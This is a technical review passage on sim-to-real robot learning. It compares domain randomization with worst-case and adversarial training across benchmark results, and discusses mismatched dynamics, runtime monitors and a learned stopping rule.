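In many tasks, engineers can accept a slow robot but not one that hits people. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, therefore separate the reward for the task from a cost for unsafe events such as collisions. Their method still maximizes the average reward over randomized simulators, but it limits a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the cost:

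$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[J_\xi(\pi)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\tilde C_\xi(\pi)\right] \le d, \qquad \tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a)$$

Here *d* is the permitted total cost, and $\tilde C_\xi$ is the sum of the penalized costs $\tilde c$ over an episode, with later costs discounted. At every step, the program tries the same action from the same state in several other randomized simulators. The penalty *v* is the variance of their predictions for the next state, summed over the state's components. Suppose four simulators predict that a robot will move at 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 metres per second after one action, and at 0.2, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.8 after another. The second action gets a penalty 68 times as large, so the policy learns to avoid it unless the total cost would still be within *d*.

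As and colleagues prove that the real robot stays within the cost limit if the penalty is at least as large as the possible effect of the simulators' errors. They note that the size of those errors can't be known without real data, so they use disagreement between simulators as a substitute. This works best when the real robot resembles the simulated ones. If every simulator leaves out gear play, they may all make the same wrong prediction, and the penalty will be too small. The policy may also avoid actions that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation. As and colleagues report that SPiDR met its safety limits on two kinds of real robot without further training.

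### Random networks instead of a trained adversary

Akkaya and colleagues disturbed OpenAI's simulated hand with random networks, which they compared with purely random disturbances and with adversaries trained in a zero-sum game. The random networks gave the best transfer between simulators. Each network keeps its weights for one episode, as in Cha's later method for TOCABI.

The network receives the positions of the fingertips and the cube, and its output changes the hand's commands:

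$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{robot}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{random}}$$

A larger α means a stronger disturbance. The network also applies forces and torques to the cube, scaled to the mass and inertia of each piece.

Akkaya and colleagues believe that random networks worked better because they provide more variety, even though a trained adversary is a stronger opponent. They give no figures for this comparison and didn't repeat it on the real hand.

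## Randomization and adversarial training compared

Several papers report scores for domain randomization and worst-case training on the same simulated robots. Randomization usually had the higher average return, while the best worst-case method usually had the higher worst-case return. The exceptions depend mainly on the size of the uncertainty set and whether the worst-case algorithm finds a good policy.

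### Nineteen simulated tasks

Tanabe and colleagues compared randomization with M2TD3, their gradient search for the worst simulator parameters, on 19 tasks with six simulated robots. Each task had one to three uncertain parameters, such as torso mass or ground friction, and most ranges were wide. For HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional running robot with two legs, the friction coefficient ranged from 0.1 to 4.0, with a default of 0.4.

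Both methods used TD3 as their base algorithm and had ten training runs per task. Each trained policy then ran for 30 episodes at every point on a grid with ten values per parameter. The worst-case return is the lowest mean return at any grid point, and the average return is the mean over the whole grid. The table shows seven of the tasks.

| Robot and uncertain parameters | Randomization, worst case | M2TD3, worst case | Randomization, average | M2TD3, average |
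|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum: pole mass | 318 | 822 | 932 | 966 |
| Ant: torso mass, one leg mass | 1,640 | 4,130 | 6,320 | 5,440 |
| Walker: friction, torso mass, thigh mass | 1,320 | 1,940 | 4,480 | 4,270 |
| HalfCheetah: friction 0.1 to 4 | 3,190 | 3,140 | 5,930 | 3,890 |
| HalfCheetah: friction 0.1 to 3 | 6,760 | 5,270 | 8,110 | 6,000 |
| Hopper: friction 0.1 to 3 | 528 | 621 | 2,570 | 2,680 |
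| Hopper: friction 0.1 to 2 | 3,420 | 2,880 | 3,440 | 2,960 |

M2TD3 had the higher worst-case return in 13 of the 19 tasks, and randomization had the higher average return in 13. Many of the gaps are small compared with the variation between training runs. In worst-case return, M2TD3 led by more than twice the standard error of the difference in seven tasks, while randomization led by that much in only one, HalfCheetah with the narrower friction range.

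The pendulum results are the strongest evidence for worst-case training. The policy had to balance poles with masses from 1 to 31, and the highest possible return was 1,000. Randomization did well over most of this range but badly with light poles. This barely lowered its average return, so an engineer who looked only at the average would have missed the problem. On the Ant, a four-legged robot, the choice is harder, because M2TD3 gained 2,490 points in the worst case but lost 880 on average.

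### Why randomization sometimes wins in the worst case

No policy can have a higher worst-case return than the solution to the max-min problem. If a policy trained with randomization has a higher worst-case return than one trained with a worst-case algorithm, the worst-case algorithm must have failed to find that solution.

When Tanabe and colleagues lowered the upper friction limit for the one-legged Hopper from 3 to 2, randomization reached a worst-case return of 3,420 and M2TD3 only 2,880. TD3 trained at the default friction alone reached 2,840, so M2TD3's search gained almost nothing. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that when returns hardly change across the parameter set, raising the average also raises the minimum.

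A softer version of M2TD3 trains against all the candidate worst cases at once, giving more weight to those that have most often been the worst. Its worst-case return was higher than randomization's in 15 of the 19 tasks, but lower on both of the narrower friction ranges.

The base algorithm can matter as much as the objective. When M2TD3 used DDPG, the predecessor of TD3, its worst-case return on the Ant task in the table fell from 4,130 to 950, well below randomization's 1,640. RARL, which trains an adversary in alternation with the robot's policy, had a lower worst-case return than randomization in 18 of the 19 tasks, but this may partly reflect the base algorithm, since RARL ran on DDPG and randomization on TD3. RARL also did worse than the DDPG version of M2TD3 in most tasks, which is a fairer comparison.

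### A second set of training runs

In *RRLS*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) introduced a benchmark suite for robust reinforcement learning and retrained the methods instead of reusing earlier scores. They used five of the same robots, each with three uncertain parameters. They based every method, including RARL, on TD3 and trained it for five million steps with each of ten random seeds. The new runs aren't fully independent, because they used Tanabe and colleagues' published code for M2TD3. The table gives the worst-case return, with the average return in brackets.

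| Robot | TD3, default parameters only | Randomization | RARL | M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −124 (2,600) | 20 (7,501) | 960 (4,651) | 2,323 (5,577) |
| HalfCheetah | −546 (2,351) | 2,211 (6,170) | −212 (207) | 2,032 (4,001) |
| Hopper | 69 (733) | 245 (1,688) | 170 (276) | 274 (1,193) |
| Humanoid, standing up | 64,577 (100,533) | 64,887 (110,940) | 67,822 (104,765) | 71,901 (109,598) |
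| Walker | 114 (2,965) | 1,318 (4,611) | 360 (2,493) | 2,214 (4,311) |

Randomization had the highest average return on all five robots, and M2TD3 had the highest worst-case return on four. Results varied so much between seeds that M2TD3's worst-case lead over randomization is clear only on the Ant.

Randomization performed better than RARL in the worst case on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, but worse on the Ant and the humanoid. The paper's text states the opposite, but both its normalized and raw scores support this ranking. On the first three tasks, RARL's average return was also lower than that of TD3 trained without variation. Zouitine and colleagues take this as an example of robust training that produces policies of little practical use.

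They also tested NR-MDP, in which the adversary mixes its own commands into the robot's. On HalfCheetah, the resulting policy earned a return of 10,990 against its own adversary. When the researchers changed the friction and masses instead, its worst-case return was −819, lower than ordinary TD3's. The same happened on the other four robots, so training against altered commands didn't prepare the policies for changes in physics.

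### HalfCheetah in the two papers

The two papers' differing statements about HalfCheetah refer to different uncertainty sets. Tanabe and colleagues describe M2TD3 as competitive with randomization or better when friction varies from 0.1 to 4, while Zouitine and colleagues name HalfCheetah as the robot on which randomization came first. When friction, torso mass and thigh mass all varied, randomization was slightly ahead in both papers, by 1,090 to 930 in Tanabe and colleagues' and by 2,211 to 2,032 in Zouitine and colleagues'. Both leads are small enough to be due to chance. When only friction and torso mass varied, M2TD3 led by 2,610 to 2,120. So neither method is clearly better in the worst case on HalfCheetah with wide ranges, although randomization is far ahead on average.

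Zouitine and colleagues suggest that training for the worst case matters less in HalfCheetah because the robot is naturally well balanced. This can only be part of the explanation, because TD3 trained at the default values had a worst-case return of −546. The robot did need training with varied physics, but either randomization or adversarial training was enough.

On each of the other four robots, the same method was also ahead in the worst case in both papers. The scores are noisy, so this agreement is better evidence than either set of scores alone. The absolute returns differ, however. For the Ant with three uncertain masses, M2TD3's worst-case return was 100 in the first paper and 2,323 in the second, so scores are comparable only within one paper.

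### A collection of specialists

Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, replace the game against an adversary with a series of ordinary training problems. Their method, IWOCS (incremental worst-case search), works as follows:

1. It trains a default policy with domain randomization.
2. It searches for the parameter setting in which the current controller does worst.
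3. It trains a specialist policy for that setting alone and adds it to the controller.
4. It repeats the search and the training until it finds no new worst setting or has used up its training steps.

Each specialist *j* comes with a critic $Q_j$, which predicts its return, and a model of how the robot moves in its setting. At every step, the controller rules out specialists whose models mispredicted the robot's last movement. From the rest, it uses the one with the lowest predicted return:

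$$a_t = \pi_{j^*}(s_t), \qquad j^* = \arg\min_j Q_j\left(s_t, \pi_j(s_t)\right)$$

If no specialist remains, the default policy takes over.

The table again gives worst-case returns, with averages in brackets. The scores for randomization and M2TD3 come from Tanabe and colleagues. The IWOCS paper reuses them, so it adds no evidence about how those two methods compare. The IWOCS values are approximate, converted back from the paper's normalized scores.

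| Robot and number of uncertain parameters | Randomization | M2TD3 | IWOCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2 | 1,640 (6,320) | 4,130 (5,440) | 900 (5,530) |
| Ant, 3 | −320 (3,620) | 100 (2,660) | −520 (2,630) |
| HalfCheetah, 2 | 2,120 (5,790) | 2,610 (4,350) | 1,830 (6,260) |
| HalfCheetah, 3 | 1,090 (5,540) | 930 (3,790) | 250 (6,190) |
| Hopper, 2 | 468 (1,890) | 533 (2,510) | 3,270 (3,730) |
| Hopper, 3 | 210 (1,500) | 284 (850) | 1,270 (3,340) |
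| Humanoid, 2 | 73,100 (106,000) | 65,000 (97,000) | 63,800 (133,000) |
| Humanoid, 3 | 54,100 (104,000) | 62,000 (109,000) | 68,800 (163,000) |
| Pendulum, 2 | 57 (918) | 356 (613) | 1,000 (1,000) |
| Walker, 2 | 2,310 (4,540) | 3,140 (4,720) | 3,800 (5,000) |
| Walker, 3 | 1,320 (4,480) | 1,940 (4,270) | 3,890 (5,860) |

IWOCS had the highest worst-case return of the three in six tasks and the highest average return in nine. The paper's headline figure, for a variant that searches a grid for the worst setting, is an average worst-case score 2.04 times that of M2TD3. That figure is unreliable because the normalized scale sets TD3 at zero and M2TD3 one unit away, and the TD3 value is wrong by a factor of ten in five of the 11 worst-case rows. For example, plain TD3 had a higher worst-case return than M2TD3 for the humanoid with two uncertain masses (73,000 against 65,000), yet M2TD3 appears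 as an improvement in the normalized table. The error doesn't change the order of the methods within a row.

The source of IWOCS's advantage is also unclear. Its specialists train with a different base algorithm, soft actor-critic, which earlier work found could make policies somewhat robust on its own. IWOCS also includes a policy trained with randomization, so the test doesn't compare adversarial training with randomization.

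The check on the robot's last movement may be just as important, because it gives IWOCS a very short memory that can help identify the current physics. Tanabe and colleagues trained policies without memory, so each had to use one compromise for both slippery and rough ground. A randomized policy with memory might avoid much of that compromise, but none of these three papers tested one.

### Linear control with much data and with little

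Fujinami and colleagues compared the two approaches on a problem simple enough for proofs. In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the next state is a linear function of the current state *X* and the control input *U*, plus random noise *W*:

$$X_{t+1} = AX_t + BU_t + W_t, \qquad U_t = KX_t$$

The controller *K* should keep both the state and the input small, and the cost is a weighted sum of their squares. The engineer doesn't know *A* and *B* and has to estimate them from *N* experiments. Statistics then gives a confidence ellipsoid, a region that very probably contains the true values and that shrinks as *N* grows. Fujinami and colleagues analysed three ways to choose *K*:

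- Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as exact.
- Domain randomization minimizes the average cost over systems drawn uniformly from the ellipsoid.
- Robust control minimizes the largest excess cost in the ellipsoid, where excess cost is the cost above that of the best controller for the same system.

With enough data, they proved the following upper bounds on the excess cost in the real system, leaving out constants and smaller terms:

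$$\text{randomization: } \frac{\operatorname{tr}(HF^{-1})}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{robust control: } \frac{d\,\|HF^{-1}\|}{N}$$

*H* measures how much estimation errors raise the cost, *F* measures how much information the experiments provide, and *d* is the number of unknown parameters. Certainty equivalence has the same bound as randomization, and no method can improve on its rate by more than a constant factor.

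The trace, tr, is the sum of all the parameters' contributions, while the bound for robust control uses the largest contribution times the number of parameters. If four parameters contribute 10, 1, 1 and 1, the trace is 13 and the other expression is 40. Robust control is designed for the case where the whole estimation error points in the most harmful direction, but real errors are usually spread over several directions. Fujinami and colleagues think robust control really is less efficient when there is a lot of data, but they haven't proved that its bound can't be improved.

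With little data, caution is more useful. In their example, the state grows by a factor of 1.05 at every step unless the controller intervenes, but the engineer estimates this factor as 1.01. Certainty equivalence chooses *K* = −0.0424, which would work if the estimate were right. But the real state still grows by a factor of 1.05 − 0.0424 = 1.0076 per step, doubling about every 92 steps. An unstable system has infinite cost, so robust control picks a controller that stabilizes every system in its set, including the real one.

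Randomization also strongly penalizes instability, because the average cost would be infinite if even one percent of the sampled systems were unstable. But Fujinami and colleagues couldn't prove that randomization needs less data than certainty equivalence, because a controller with a low average cost could still have a very high, though finite, cost near the true system. In 500 simulated repetitions with a system of three state variables, randomization and robust control both achieved stability with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. As the data increased, the cost of randomization fell faster than that of robust control.

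This result has limited relevance to robots because it assumes that the true system lies in the set and that the set shrinks as data accumulate, which hand-chosen ranges don't do. Infinite cost also makes the average behave much like a worst case. A simulated robot that falls usually loses only a limited amount of reward, so ordinary randomization can produce a controller that falls under a few simulated conditions but moves faster under others.

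### A worst-case method on a real A1

Evidence from real robots is scarcer. Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization*, tested a worst-case method on the four-legged Unitree A1. The method trains the controller in a single simulator with default parameters and lowers an action's predicted return if a small change in the dynamics would make that return much worse.

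The size of this penalty depends on an uncertainty set around the default parameters $\bar w$. Zhang and colleagues call the set adversarial because it gives more room to the parameters that affect the predicted return most:

$$\Omega = \left\{\bar w + \alpha\tilde w : \|\tilde w / d\|_2 \le 1\right\}$$

Here *d* is the vector of the predicted return's sensitivities to each parameter, scaled to length one, and α sets the overall size of the variation. In the paper's example, a particle has to move four units horizontally and three vertically to reach a target. The scaled sensitivities are 0.8 and 0.6, so the horizontal friction factor may vary by up to 0.8α and the vertical one by up to 0.6α.

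In a simulated walking task with changed ground friction, the adversarial method raised the return from 684 to 970. Training without an adversary, but with an ordinary penalty on the size of the network's weights, reached 907.

On the real A1, Zhang and colleagues compared policies trained with and without the adversarial set, using 50 trials per method. Both had learned to stand and walk almost perfectly in simulation. On the robot, the policy trained with the set stood about as well as in simulation, while the other failed to stand up. In the walking task, the policy trained without the set hardly moved the legs. The other moved all four and went faster, but still walked worse than in simulation.

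In the trials, adversarial training worked better than training in one fixed simulator. Randomization often brings the same kind of improvement, but the comparison policy was trained without randomization, so the trials don't show which method is better. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining the two for harder tasks.

### Searching for disturbances that make a robot fall

Random tests can miss dangerous disturbances that depend on precise timing. Suppose a walking robot gets a small push from one of four directions at each of ten successive steps, and only one sequence of directions makes it fall. Random pushes produce that sequence about once in a million attempts. A search can find it much sooner by building on pushes that have already brought the robot closer to falling.

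*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that searches for disturbances that make learned controllers of four-legged robots fail. It showed that sequences of weak disturbances can make even state-of-the-art robust controllers fail badly. A controller can therefore pass many random tests and still have serious weaknesses.

How much this matters depends on where the robot works. Some of these sequences may never occur outdoors, because wind gusts aren't timed to make a robot fall. A person trying to topple the robot could come much closer to producing them.

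Engineers can add the sequences they find to the training simulator and retrain the policy. They then need to repeat the search, because the new policy may have different weaknesses.

### When each method has the advantage

The choice depends first on how often the hard conditions occur and what a failure costs. In the previous section's invented friction table, policy A earns 10 on the most slippery floor and about 91 on average on the other four floors. The more cautious policy C earns 45 and about 71. If a fraction *q* of the robot's floors are that slippery, and policy A's fall there costs an extra *F* points, A has the higher expected return as long as

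$$q < \frac{20}{55+F}$$

With no extra penalty for falling, A is better until slippery floors make up 36 percent of the total. That threshold drops to about two percent if the penalty is 1,000 points, and to 0.2 percent if it is 10,000. A large penalty for falling can therefore justify the cautious policy even when slippery floors are rare.

An engineer who can estimate both *q* and *F* can include them in the average return and use ordinary randomization. However, a floor with a frequency of 0.2 percent appears in only one training episode in 500. Sampling that floor more often, or training on the worst fraction of episodes as EPOpt does, gives the policy more practice on it.

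When nobody knows how often each condition occurs, the max-min objective removes the need to guess. The result then depends heavily on the limits of the uncertainty set, which should exclude floors no robot could walk on. The Hopper and HalfCheetah results suggest that randomization is the better first choice, even for worst-case performance, if the set is narrow and returns vary little within it. Worst-case training can help most when the set is wide and contains a small region that is hard but manageable, such as the light poles in the pendulum task.

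Even then, the algorithm has to find a good policy. M2TD3 did better than RARL overall in the benchmarks, but results differ so much between random seeds that a single training run of each is a poor basis for choosing between them. With two or three uncertain parameters, engineers can train several policies with each method and test them all on the same grid of parameter values, as Tanabe and colleagues did. With many more parameters, the grid becomes too large, and engineers have to search for bad cases instead, as Shi and colleagues do with disturbances.

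## When real dynamics fall outside the randomized range

Randomization and worst-case training both optimize a policy over a chosen set of simulators. If the real robot moves in a way that none of those simulators reproduces, a high return across the set does not reliably predict how the policy will perform on the robot.

### Four kinds of mismatch

Real dynamics can be out of range for four reasons:

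- A value lies beyond its range. The floor might have a friction coefficient of 0.2 when training covered only 0.4 to 0.8.
- The simulator lacks an effect. Examples are bending links, gear play and batteries that lose voltage under load. Cha and colleagues add friction that changes as a joint starts to move, gears whose response depends on the preceding load, and cogging, a magnetic pull that varies with the motor's position.
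- Training never sampled the combination. Suppose a cart moving at 1 metre per second brakes by locking its wheels. It needs 26 centimetres on a slippery floor (friction 0.2) with a delay of 10 milliseconds, and 16 centimetres on a rough floor (0.8) with a delay of 100. If training included only these two pairings, the policy has no practice with the 35 centimetres that a slippery floor and a long delay require together.
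- The machine changes. Parts wear, motors heat up, and engineers replace components.

Drawing each parameter independently can produce any combination of values within the ranges, but it rarely produces one where many parameters are near their limits at once. The chance that ten parameters all fall in the worst fifth of their ranges is about one in ten million. A distribution fitted to recordings, or to a policy's successes, may leave out some combinations altogether.

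Wider ranges help with a wrong value but not with a missing effect. Cha and colleagues treat the reality gap as an extra torque at the joints, $\Delta\tau_{\text{real}}$, that depends on the robot's state. For randomization to cover it, the simulator must be able to produce that torque with some parameter setting ξ:

$$\Delta\tau_{\text{real}} \in \left\{\Delta\tau(\cdot\,;\xi) : \xi \in \Xi\right\}$$

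Here Ξ contains every setting the simulator allows. If no parameter makes friction depend on the motor's position, no choice of ranges will include cogging. Some simulators model an effect but don't let the training program vary it. Cha and colleagues give contact softness as an example.

### A floor more slippery than any in training

Suppose a robot arm pushes a block at 1 metre per second and must let go so that the block slides to a stop on a mark. By the earlier formula, $d = v^2/(2\mu g)$, the block slides about 13 centimetres at a friction coefficient of 0.4 and about 25 at 0.2. A policy trained on coefficients from 0.4 to 0.8 never had to let go more than 13 centimetres before the mark. If it lets go at that distance on a floor with a coefficient of 0.2, the block overshoots the mark by about 13 centimetres.

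Memory may not correct this. Under Bayes' rule, a value with zero probability in the training distribution keeps zero probability whatever the evidence. An ideal estimator would therefore settle on 0.4, the closest value in the training range, and further slides would only concentrate the estimate there. A neural network doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, so it might respond to an unusually long slide by letting go even earlier, but training never tested whether its response to such slides was right.

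Moving slowly makes the error much smaller. At 0.2 metres per second, the block slides 0.5 centimetres at a coefficient of 0.4 and 1 centimetre at 0.2, so the policy misses by only half a centimetre. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend limiting a robot's speed when it first runs on real hardware, because slow movements are less sensitive to errors in the model.

### OpenAI's 2018 policy on a changed hand

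OpenAI's robot hand is the best-documented case of a machine that changed. In 2019, Akkaya and colleagues took the exact policy that had turned a block in 2018 and tested it on their current hand, again in ten real trials.

| | Average in simulation | Average on the real hand | Median on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2018 | 43.4 | 18.8 | 13 |
| Rerun in 2019 | 33.8 | 4.0 | 2 |

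Akkaya and colleagues write that the policy did worse "presumably because both our physical setup and simulation have changed". But the policy's weights were fixed, so changing the simulation could affect only its simulated score. The drop on the real hand must have come from the hardware, the sensors, the control software or chance.

The team had made many changes to the hand. They covered more of each fingertip with rubber to improve its grip, which could easily have changed fingertip friction by more than the 30 percent that the 2018 ranges allowed. They fitted a larger pulley at the wrist, so the same tendon force produced more torque but the same tendon movement turned the joint less. They also replaced the parts that keep the tendons tight, and manually set the motors' torque limits to the lowest values that still moved the fingers reliably.

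Chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The two real averages have standard errors of 5.4 and 1.7, so the difference of 14.8 targets is about 2.6 times its standard error. However, the size of the drop is uncertain after only ten trials. Akkaya and colleagues didn't reverse the changes one at a time or report whether the new hand's friction or torque lay outside the 2018 ranges. The rerun therefore shows that a policy can stop working when its hardware changes, but the cause can't be traced to a particular change.

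The old policy's score fell by 22 percent in the new simulator, which the team had calibrated to recordings of the real hand. This gave some warning of the 79 percent drop on the hand itself. The comparison with ADR showed that retraining in this simulator with the old ranges didn't help.

### Failures on other robots

In Cha and colleagues' hardest test, the humanoid TOCABI had to walk on soft ground at 0.4 metres per second with modified feet and extra batteries on its body. They trained policies from several random seeds with each method. The robot collapsed with every policy trained by ordinary domain randomization. Policies trained with random joint torques and offsets, similar to Campanaro's, moved erratically and didn't keep to the commanded speed. Those trained with Cha's random networks all walked steadily. Because the test combined extra mass, different feet and soft ground, it's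 unclear which of them made the robot fall. But a single unlucky training run is unlikely to explain the falls, since they happened with every seed.

*Beyond Domain Randomization* reports a similar failure on a real two-legged robot. A policy trained with ordinary randomization failed all five trials with a 15-kilogram load, about 80 percent of the robot's own weight, and all five on an oil-covered floor. The mismatches are easier to identify in this case because the load and the friction were both outside their training ranges.

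Sometimes engineers choose an unrealistic value because it makes training easier. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) describes an earlier set-up in which the rubber pads of a simulated gripper had a friction coefficient of 100. Two pads that each press with a force *N* can hold an object of mass *m* if

$$2\mu N \ge mg$$

Holding a part that weighs 100 grams requires a force of only 0.005 newtons per pad with a friction coefficient of 100, but about 1 newton with a coefficient of 0.5. Almost any touch in the simulator therefore counted as a firm grasp, which the researchers found to be a significant source of the reality gap. They couldn't simply switch to a low value because, in their first attempts, policies trained from scratch with low friction learned nothing. They compared coefficients from 0.5 to 2 and settled on 2.

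Static friction, the resistance a joint must overcome before it moves, caused a similar conflict in *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The researchers measured it on their robot and added it to the simulator, but the simulated robot then stood still throughout training. They instead multiplied the measured value by a random factor between 0 and 1.2. Some simulated robots had almost no static friction, so the policy could learn to move, and it worked on the real robot. The researchers note that static friction may change with wear. A rise of more than 20 percent above the measured value would take the robot out of the randomized range.

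### When randomization works beyond its range

Policies sometimes cope with conditions absent from training. Kumar's Unitree A1 carried twice its largest training load, and Lee's ANYmal crossed mud and snow after training only on rigid ground. OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand kept working with a rubber glove on and with its fingers tied together. When Akkaya and colleagues covered the hand and the cube with a blanket, the hand still turned several faces and flipped the cube several times.

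These tests weren't quantified, so they show only that the policy didn't fail immediately, which is much weaker evidence than a success rate. The blanket also interfered mainly with the cameras, so it tested the policy's tolerance of bad observations more than of different physics.

A controller trained with randomization is most likely to handle a new effect when it resembles a setting from training. With a glove one millimetre thick, for example, opposite fingers touch the cube roughly as if it were two millimetres wider. ADR had already varied the cube's width by more than that, and had also varied friction. Training included nothing as similar to tied fingers, but its random networks often stopped fingers from moving as commanded. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it.

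An effect missing from the simulator may resemble a randomized one during only some movements. Suppose a joint has one degree of play in its gears. When the motor reverses, it must cross this gap before it moves the joint. At 50 degrees per second, that takes 20 milliseconds, so the play acts like a short delay. At 5 degrees per second, it takes 200 milliseconds. Training a policy with delays of up to 40 milliseconds therefore covers something like the fast reversal but not the slow one. The robot might run well but tremble when standing still.

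A sagging battery is a simpler case, because a robot that loses ten percent of its available torque to low voltage behaves much like one with motors ten percent weaker, which many training distributions include. The match is imperfect because voltage drops most when the motors work hardest. Soft ground resembles the commonly randomized parameters less closely, since a foot sinks under load and the leg has to travel further before it can push the body forward.

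### Why scores in simulation miss the problem

A simulated test normally draws its parameters from the same ranges as training, so it doesn't cover real values outside those ranges or effects the simulator lacks. In the sliding example, a policy could stop the block perfectly at every friction coefficient from 0.4 to 0.8, but we couldn't tell from its score how it would perform on a floor with a coefficient of 0.2.

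*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) describes how this can happen with walking robots. If the simulated loads are too heavy, the policy may learn to hold the body too high, and the real robot tips over. If the loads are too light, the robot may crouch so low that its feet hit things. If the simulated floors have too much grip, the policy relies on traction that the real floor doesn't provide. The paper calls these failures "invisible to standard return-based validation in simulation", because the simulated robot walks well in every case.

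*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) shows that a policy trained without randomization can do slightly better in simulation than a randomized one and still fail on the real robot. At one level of the simulated course, a policy trained and tested without randomization survived 95 percent of runs, compared with 91 percent for the corresponding randomized policy. On the real bicycle, policies trained without randomization caused strong vibrations and an immediate fall.

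Engineers can check how well simulation predicts reality by testing several policies in both. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the sim-to-real correlation coefficient:

$$\text{SRCC} = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the score of policy *i* in simulation and $y_i$ is its score on the real robot. A value near 1 means improvements in simulation usually carry over to the robot, and a value near 0 means simulated scores don't predict real ones. For the six block policies that OpenAI trained in 2019, the published averages give a coefficient of about 0.67. This is fairly high, but very uncertain because there are so few policies.

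A success rate measured on the real robot shows that a policy fails, but not why. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that two policies with the same rate can differ greatly in robustness, and that some of their failures may be far more serious than others. Finding the cause requires comparing movements.

### Tests before the robot runs freely

One such comparison is offline replay. Engineers record the real robot's actions and states, apply the same actions in the simulator, and measure how far apart the two sets of states are:

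$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{replay}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|s_t^{\text{sim}} - s_t^{\text{real}}\right\|^2$$

The simulated robot doesn't react to its errors during the replay, because the actions are fixed. The test needs only a recording, so engineers can repeat it with many parameter settings at no risk to the robot.

The pattern of errors can help identify the kind of mismatch. If the error falls steadily as the friction coefficient decreases to 0.4, the bottom of the range, the true value is probably lower. If the error stays well above the sensors' noise at every setting, the simulator probably leaves out a physical effect. If some setting inside the range reproduces the recording, the simulator is adequate for that movement, though perhaps not for others.

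In 2019, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI sent the same commands to a real robot hand and a simulated one and found that the joints moved visibly differently. But the hands were holding nothing, so the comparison couldn't reveal errors in the simulated friction between the fingers and the block.

Replay is also less useful for machines that have to balance. Even in a good simulator, a tiny error can grow until the robot falls over, because the recorded actions don't correct the error. Engineers can avoid this by replaying short segments that each start from a recorded state, as DROPO does.

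Testing in a second simulator needs no recordings. It can reveal that a policy depends on one engine's contact calculations, as with Lei's humanoid policies. But it can miss effects that both simulators leave out. If both treat the ground as rigid, a policy can pass both tests and still fall on a soft mat.

A third test uses values that engineers held out of training. A policy that releases the sliding block 13 centimetres before the mark overshoots by 1.8 centimetres at a friction coefficient of 0.35, by 4.2 at 0.3 and by 12.7 at 0.2. If the task allows an error of three centimetres, the policy can tolerate floors with coefficients down to about 0.32. The test shows how much margin the policy has, but not whether the real floor lies within it.

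The gap between training and test conditions can be small. In *Physics Filtering Favors the Generalization of Robot Learning* (2026), a four-legged robot trained on terrain levels 0 to 0.90, with varied loads and disturbances, and was then tested on levels 0.92 to 1.00. The policy trained with standard randomization failed when conditions were far enough from training, while a version with an added filter, PhyFilter, did better. On real terrain, the fully randomized policy did worse than a PhyFilter policy trained only on flat ground. Cha and colleagues similarly ran an out-of-range test in simulation by extending their reference training ranges by ten percent.

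### Monitoring the robot while it runs

Some mismatches appear only during use, when the robot steps onto a new floor or a part begins to wear. A monitor can detect them by comparing each movement with a prediction. In the sliding example, the block starts at 1 metre per second. After a tenth of a second, its speed should be at most 0.61 metres per second for any coefficient from 0.4 to 0.8, but on the slippery floor it is 0.80. If the speed sensor's typical error is 0.03 metres per second, the difference is more than six times that error, so the monitor can raise an alarm while the block is still moving.

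Smaller mismatches are harder to separate from noise. If a monitor checks 100 readings per second and raises an alarm whenever one is more than three standard deviations off, normally distributed noise alone triggers it about once every four seconds. Averaging several readings reduces false alarms, but a robot may fall before the monitor has collected enough of them.

A monitor can use several learned models instead of a fixed prediction and measure the disagreement between their predictions. *Beyond Domain Randomization* uses a set of prediction networks this way during training to keep the policy from exploiting situations that the networks predict badly. As with SPiDR's safety penalty, disagreement isn't reliable by itself, because all the models can share the same error. Comparing the prediction with what happened avoids this weakness, but this is possible only after the robot has moved.

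### A rule for when to stop

Most monitors have an alarm threshold that engineers choose by experience. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, developed a stopping rule with a mathematical guarantee. Their setting is imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's actions. The learner receives two kinds of recordings:

- the expert's states and actions in the training environment, which could be a simulator,
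- the same expert's states, without the actions, in the test environment, whose dynamics may differ in any way.

The learner must produce a policy and a rule for when that policy should stop. The rule is complete if the policy rarely stops in the training environment. It is sound if, in the test environment, the policy's cost up to the stopping point is at most slightly higher than the expert's would be. Soundness alone would allow a useless policy that always stops, and completeness alone would allow a possibly dangerous one that never does.

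For policies without random choices, their algorithm, SeqRejectron, works as follows:

1. It finds all the candidate policies that reproduce every recorded action of the expert, and chooses one of them, $\pi_0$, to run.
2. It uses the recordings from the test environment to select a small set Φ of other candidates, the validators.
3. It runs $\pi_0$ and stops at the first step *h* at which any validator would choose a different action:

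$$\tau = \min\left\{h : \pi_h(s_h) \ne \pi_{0,h}(s_h) \text{ for some } \pi \in \Phi\right\}$$

The recorded actions constrain the candidates to act similarly in familiar states, but the candidates may disagree in unfamiliar ones. The expert is assumed to be one of the candidates, but which one is unknown. The algorithm must still stop before $\pi_0$ departs from the expert.

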